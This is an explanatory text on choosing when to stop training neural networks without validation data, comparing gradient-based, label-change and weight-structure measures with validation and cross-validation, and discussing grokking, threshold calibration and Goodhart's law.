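Another reason to use a training-set measure is that some tests take a lot of compute, though many take little. Li, Fan and Zhou had to train each OLMoE checkpoint to follow instructions before they could run their benchmarks, but scoring ordinary validation images is much quicker. In *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025) report that scoring a 1% validation set on ImageNet took 16 seconds, while one pass through the training set took about 11 minutes. Their own training-set measure added 2.5 seconds, so using it instead of validation would save about 2% of the training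 time.

An internal measure can help researchers see what has changed inside a model, even if they have plenty of labels. In He and colleagues' experiments, inspecting a network's internal route helped predict what it could learn later, but test accuracy did not. Circuit measures suit this purpose, although they take more computation than an accuracy test.

### Stopping without a validation set

Most attempts to do without held-out data concern early stopping. Developers normally monitor the loss on a validation set, stop training when it has not improved for some time, and keep the best checkpoint. The aim is to detect when a network starts to overfit, which is nearly the opposite of detecting when it starts to generalise, but researchers have compared training-set measures with validation most directly in this setting.

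Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, proposed a rule based on noise in the gradient. The gradient for each weight is an average over M training examples, so it has a sampling error like any other average. Call this average $g_k$ for weight k, and let $\hat\Sigma_k$ be its variance from example to example. Even if the true gradient were zero, $g_k^2$ would typically be about $\hat\Sigma_k/M$ by chance. For a model with D weights, the rule stops training when

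$$1-\frac{M}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{g_k^2}{\hat\Sigma_k}>0.$$

If the gradient for one weight has a standard deviation of 2 across 100 examples, the sampling error of its average is 0.2. An average gradient of 0.6 then gives a squared ratio of (0.6/0.2)² = 9, and an average of 0.1 gives 0.25. Training stops when the mean squared ratio over all weights falls below 1, because the gradient then mostly reflects which examples happened to be in the training set.

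Mahsereci and colleagues tried the gradient rule on 200 examples from a breast-cancer dataset. When they held out 60 of these for validation, the validation loss fell throughout training, so it gave no stopping point. The rule stopped training a little too early, but its model trained on all 200 examples and reached a lower test loss than the model trained on the remaining 140 ever did. On handwritten digits, with 10,000 validation images, the rule matched or beat validation in three runs with small batches. It did slightly worse than validation in a run that used the whole training set at every step.

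Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, retested the rule against five-fold cross-validation. These are the test errors:

| Data | Gradient-noise rule | Cross-validation | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.84% | 4.84% | 4.96% |
| Handwritten digits, half the labels random | 24.63% | 17.86% | 25.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.76% | 51.64% | 64.19% |
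| CIFAR-10, half the labels random | 73.17% | 72.56% | 75.96% |

The rule always improved on training to the end but never beat cross-validation. Forouzesh and Thiran's own measure, gradient disparity, did better. It is the distance between the gradients of two batches of training examples. When the distance is large, a step that helps one batch may do little for the other, so the network is probably learning the peculiarities of each batch. On scans of injured knees, stopping training with this measure led to slightly better diagnoses than five-fold cross-validation in all three tasks.

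That comparison gives gradient disparity an advantage, because each network in the cross-validation trained on only four-fifths of the scans. In an experiment on digits with half the labels random, Forouzesh and Thiran also used cross-validation to choose a stopping point and then retrained on all the data. This gave 97.31% accuracy, compared with 97.32% for gradient disparity. On a harder image task gradient disparity was still more accurate, but no method reached 4% accuracy. Some of the advantage of these rules therefore comes from the extra training data, not from choosing a better stopping point.

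Early stopping matters more when some training labels are wrong. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), networks tend to fit the correct labels first, and stopping early usually brings little benefit if the labels are clean and the classes truly separable. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) uses this order in a method called Label Wave, which counts the training examples whose predicted label changes from one pass through the training set to the next. The count falls while the network learns general patterns and rises when it begins to fit the wrong labels, so the method stops training at the count's first minimum.

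On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, Label Wave reached 81.6% test accuracy, close to the 81.8% of the best checkpoint. Ordinary validation reached 80.3% with 5% of the data held out and 77.4% with 30%. Yuan and colleagues say the method does not apply when there is little or no label noise, because the count may then have no such minimum. Validation can also work with noisy labels. Toner (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, found that in many typical settings a validation set with the same kind of errors as the training set gives near-optimal stopping, so its labels don't need cleaning.

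Gradient-weight alignment, the measure that Hölzl and colleagues timed, is meant for clean data too. For each training example, it compares the direction in which the example pushes the weights, $g_i$, with the direction of the weights themselves, w:

$$\gamma_i=\frac{g_i\cdot w}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

They average these scores and divide by a term that grows when a few unusual examples dominate. To save computation they use only the last layer. They then keep the checkpoint at which the measure peaks, ignoring the first tenth of training. The test accuracies for two kinds of image network are averages of three runs:

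| Network and data | 10% held out | 1% held out | Gradient-weight alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.10% | 79.99% | 81.57% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 75.23% | 74.75% | 75.70% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 73.01% | 73.46% | 73.28% |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86% | 90.62% | 89.73% |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 82.30% | 83.01% | 82.55% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24% | 71.60% | 71.25% |

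Hölzl and colleagues suggest that their measure can make validation sets redundant. The table supports doing without one on these tasks, although holding out 1% for validation gave higher accuracy in four of the six rows. Most of the differences are no larger than those between repeated runs.

Whether a training-set measure beats validation can depend on the size of the validation set. In *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025) tracked how the correlations between neurons changed from one pass to the next, and stopped training when the changes levelled off. They used a tenth of the standard training set of handwritten digits. Networks stopped by their main rule were 1.6 points more accurate than those stopped by validation when validation took half of those examples, but 0.7 points less accurate when it took a tenth. On pictures of clothing,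 they were 0.7 points more accurate in the first case and 1.1 points less accurate in the second.

Other recent rules stop training when the weights settle. *TopoTuner* (2026) ends fine-tuning once the structure of chosen weight matrices barely changes between passes, and *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) monitors the spectrum of one matrix in the first layer. *GradES* (2025) freezes each matrix separately when its gradients change by less than a threshold. The paper reports that fine-tuning was 1.6 to 7.2 times as fast, with 1.2% higher average accuracy on language tasks.

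None of these rules is safe for a run that might grok, because a network that has memorised its training set can look settled for thousands of steps before it generalises. Forouzesh and Thiran warn that measures comparing gradients become uninformative when the gradients are very small, as they often are on a grokking plateau.

If there is enough computing time, training to the end and choosing among saved checkpoints afterwards is safer than stopping early. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections, using ordinary validation data. No criterion was best in every case. Using validation accuracy to choose among the checkpoints of a completed run often worked well, but using it to decide when to stop as well could give worse results, because a stopped run has no later checkpoints to choose from.

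### Deciding with 500 labelled examples

Suppose a developer has 500 labelled examples and expects about 90% accuracy. Holding out 100 costs a fifth of the data and gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{100}}=0.03,$$

or 3 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 84 to 96%. Comparing two checkpoints on the same 100 examples is only a little more precise. If the later one corrects five mistakes and makes two new ones, it leads by 3 points with a standard error of about 2.6. The validation set therefore cannot reliably separate 88% from 91%.

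How much the missing fifth matters depends on the task. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, a network with a 10% error after training on 500 would have an 11.2% error after training on 400. These are the main options:

| Option | Networks trained | Examples used for the final network | Standard error of the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out 100 | 1 | 400 | 3 points |
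| Hold out 100 to choose the stopping step, then retrain on everything | 2 | 500 | 3 points, for the first network |
| Five-fold cross-validation, then retrain on everything | 6 | 500 | About 1.3 points, for networks trained on 400 |
| Hold out 25 | 1 | 475 | 6 points |
| Training-set measure | 1, plus calibration runs | 500 | No estimate |

Training on 500 examples is usually quick, so cross-validation is the best default. The developer can average the curves from the five folds to choose a stopping step for the final network. That step may come too early, since onsets vary between runs. If longer training does no harm, the developer can avoid this by training well past the latest of the five onsets.

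A tiny validation set may also be enough. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) varied the number of validation labels in two text-classification tasks and concluded that a few dozen sufficed. The final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.007, less than it varied between random starts. Another option is to keep the last checkpoint. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that more validation data improved the choice of checkpoint for models learning mathematics, but could not establish that the chosen checkpoint was better than the last one.

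With the training-set measure, a developer can train on all 500 examples in a single run, but can't tell whether the network gets 90% or 70% of new cases right. The measure is therefore reasonable mainly when labels are scarce, the run is long and expensive, and a final test will follow on examples collected later.

### Checking a measure before relying on it

A developer who does want to rely on a training-set measure should take these steps:

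1. Choose the measure before the run, and write down which training examples it uses and what change counts as an alarm.
2. Set the threshold on separate runs, including some that never generalise.
3. Compare the measure with an alarm based on the step count and one based on the training loss.
4. Report the lead time and the false-alarm rate together, on fresh runs.
5. Test the final model on held-out data.

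*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers usually derive progress measures from a finished network and then apply them to its earlier checkpoints, which cannot show whether the measures predict anything. This is why it matters to choose the measure before training.

Developers can set the threshold with a method from *StopLoss* (2026), which covers alarms for AI agents that are about to fail. They take runs in which the alarm should stay silent, here those that never generalise, and note the highest value the measure reaches in each. With 40 such runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, two may set off the alarm, so the threshold goes just above the third-highest value. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% takes at least 59 new runs that never generalise, even if the alarm stays silent in all of them.

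The failed runs should resemble the successful ones as closely as possible. Networks trained on random labels are easy to produce, but a measure may distinguish them for reasons unrelated to generalisation, such as the larger weights they need. Runs that differ from successful ones only in their random initialisation are a harder test. Xu also compared real training with random walks whose steps had the same lengths but random directions. This comparison shows how much of a trend would appear on any long path through weight space.

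The step count alone is a surprisingly strong baseline. If the calibration runs generalise between steps 4,000 and 6,000, an alarm fixed at step 3,500 gives 500 to 2,500 steps of warning without measuring anything. But it also goes off in every run that reaches step 3,500 and never generalises, so a useful measure must raise fewer false alarms or follow the onset more closely. Training loss is already available at every step, and in Howe's language-model experiments it ranked the onsets as well as a more elaborate alarm.

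Summaries of lead time should include late alarms. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, including the one late alarm lowers the median lead from 1,068 steps to 574, with a 95% interval from 226 steps late to 2,426 steps early.

Stopping training as soon as the measure signals coming generalisation can be too early. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) recommends stopping when its measure crosses a threshold, on average about 1,020 steps before grokking, and states that this loses no accuracy. By the paper's own timing, however, the network has not yet generalised at that point, and most of Golwala's early stops failed for the same reason. *Spectral Entropy Collapse* more sensibly recommends abandoning settings that leave the measure well above the threshold for more than 30,000 steps. In its experiments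 on simple networks, this rule identified every configuration that failed to grok.

The developer should settle on a checkpoint before the final test, because *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that scoring a checkpoint on the examples used to select it can overstate the gain. The test should also match the model's purpose. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) selected agent checkpoints by their success rate on held-out questions, because validation loss was a misleading guide to which was best.

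### Thresholds that do not transfer

A threshold that works for one model may be wrong for a closely related one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used the spectral exponent α to decide when to stop training models that classify crashes, with Prakash and Martin's value of 2 as the threshold. For the language model BERT, α fell below 2 at epoch 5, before the validation loss began to rise at epoch 7. For ALBERT, a variant that shares weights between layers, α fell below 2 at epoch 11.2 on average, about three epochs after a validation-based rule would have stopped training. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes the delay to the shared weights.

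Hölzl and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried the two stopping thresholds that Forouzesh and Thiran had proposed for gradient disparity. One always stopped training too early, and the other rarely triggered. They also had to adapt their own rule to fine-tuning. Alignment in a pretrained network starts high, dips and then rises, so they look for the peak only after the dip.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* recommends re-estimating its threshold from three to five completed runs for every new task or architecture. This is good advice, but those runs still need held-out data, and they should include some that fail to generalise.

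### When training optimises the measure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Weight size is a natural test case, because weight decay makes training reduce it directly. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) studies tasks in which a model needs something other than small weights to generalise. In one, the model has to recover a list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few weighted sums.

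Suppose the true list is (0, 1) and the only training example is the sum $a_1+2a_2=2$. Weight decay favours the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0.4, 0.8). This solution is wrong, although it fits the training example perfectly and has a smaller sum of squares than the true list (0.8 against 1). A penalty on the sum of absolute values instead favours the true list, whose sum is 1, over (0.4, 0.8), whose sum is 1.2.

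In Notsawo and colleagues' full version of this task, weight decay alone caused an abrupt change in the error on new data, but the model did not generalise. An alarm based on shrinking weights could easily give a false positive here. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, similarly found that training dominated by weight decay only produces what they call token uniformity, which is not sufficient for grokking. Such an alarm could also miss real generalisation. When Notsawo and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 97 with the absolute-value penalty in place of weight decay, it generalised while the usual measure of weight size rose.

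These results show that optimising a measure need not produce generalisation. A more direct test would be to add a measure that tracks held-out accuracy to the training objective and check whether it still does so. Sun suggests training models to increase circuit stability, but nobody seems to have published such a test for it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses how misleading such a measure can be, writing it as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, selecting for high M weakens its correlation with G only very slowly. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of G, the correlation becomes negative among the highest values of M. Using the measure to pick the best of thousands of checkpoints also selects for high M, even if the measure is not part of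 the training objective.

### Data unlike the training set

A measure computed on the training examples does not show whether a network will do worse on data from elsewhere, and neither does a validation set from the same source as those examples. The ViT networks that Hölzl and colleagues selected by alignment scored 73.3% on ImageNet's standard test images but 60.5% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs.

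Hölzl and colleagues report that selecting checkpoints by alignment makes models more robust to blur, noise and other image corruptions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, networks selected this way scored 0.55 points higher than those selected with a 10% validation set. But the alignment-selected networks also scored 0.47 points higher on clean images, so most of the gain probably comes from having more training data. On corrupted ImageNet images the gain was 0.67 points, and reducing the validation set from 10% to 1% alone gave about 0.5. A developer who expects blurred photographs in use still needs some labelled ones to test on.
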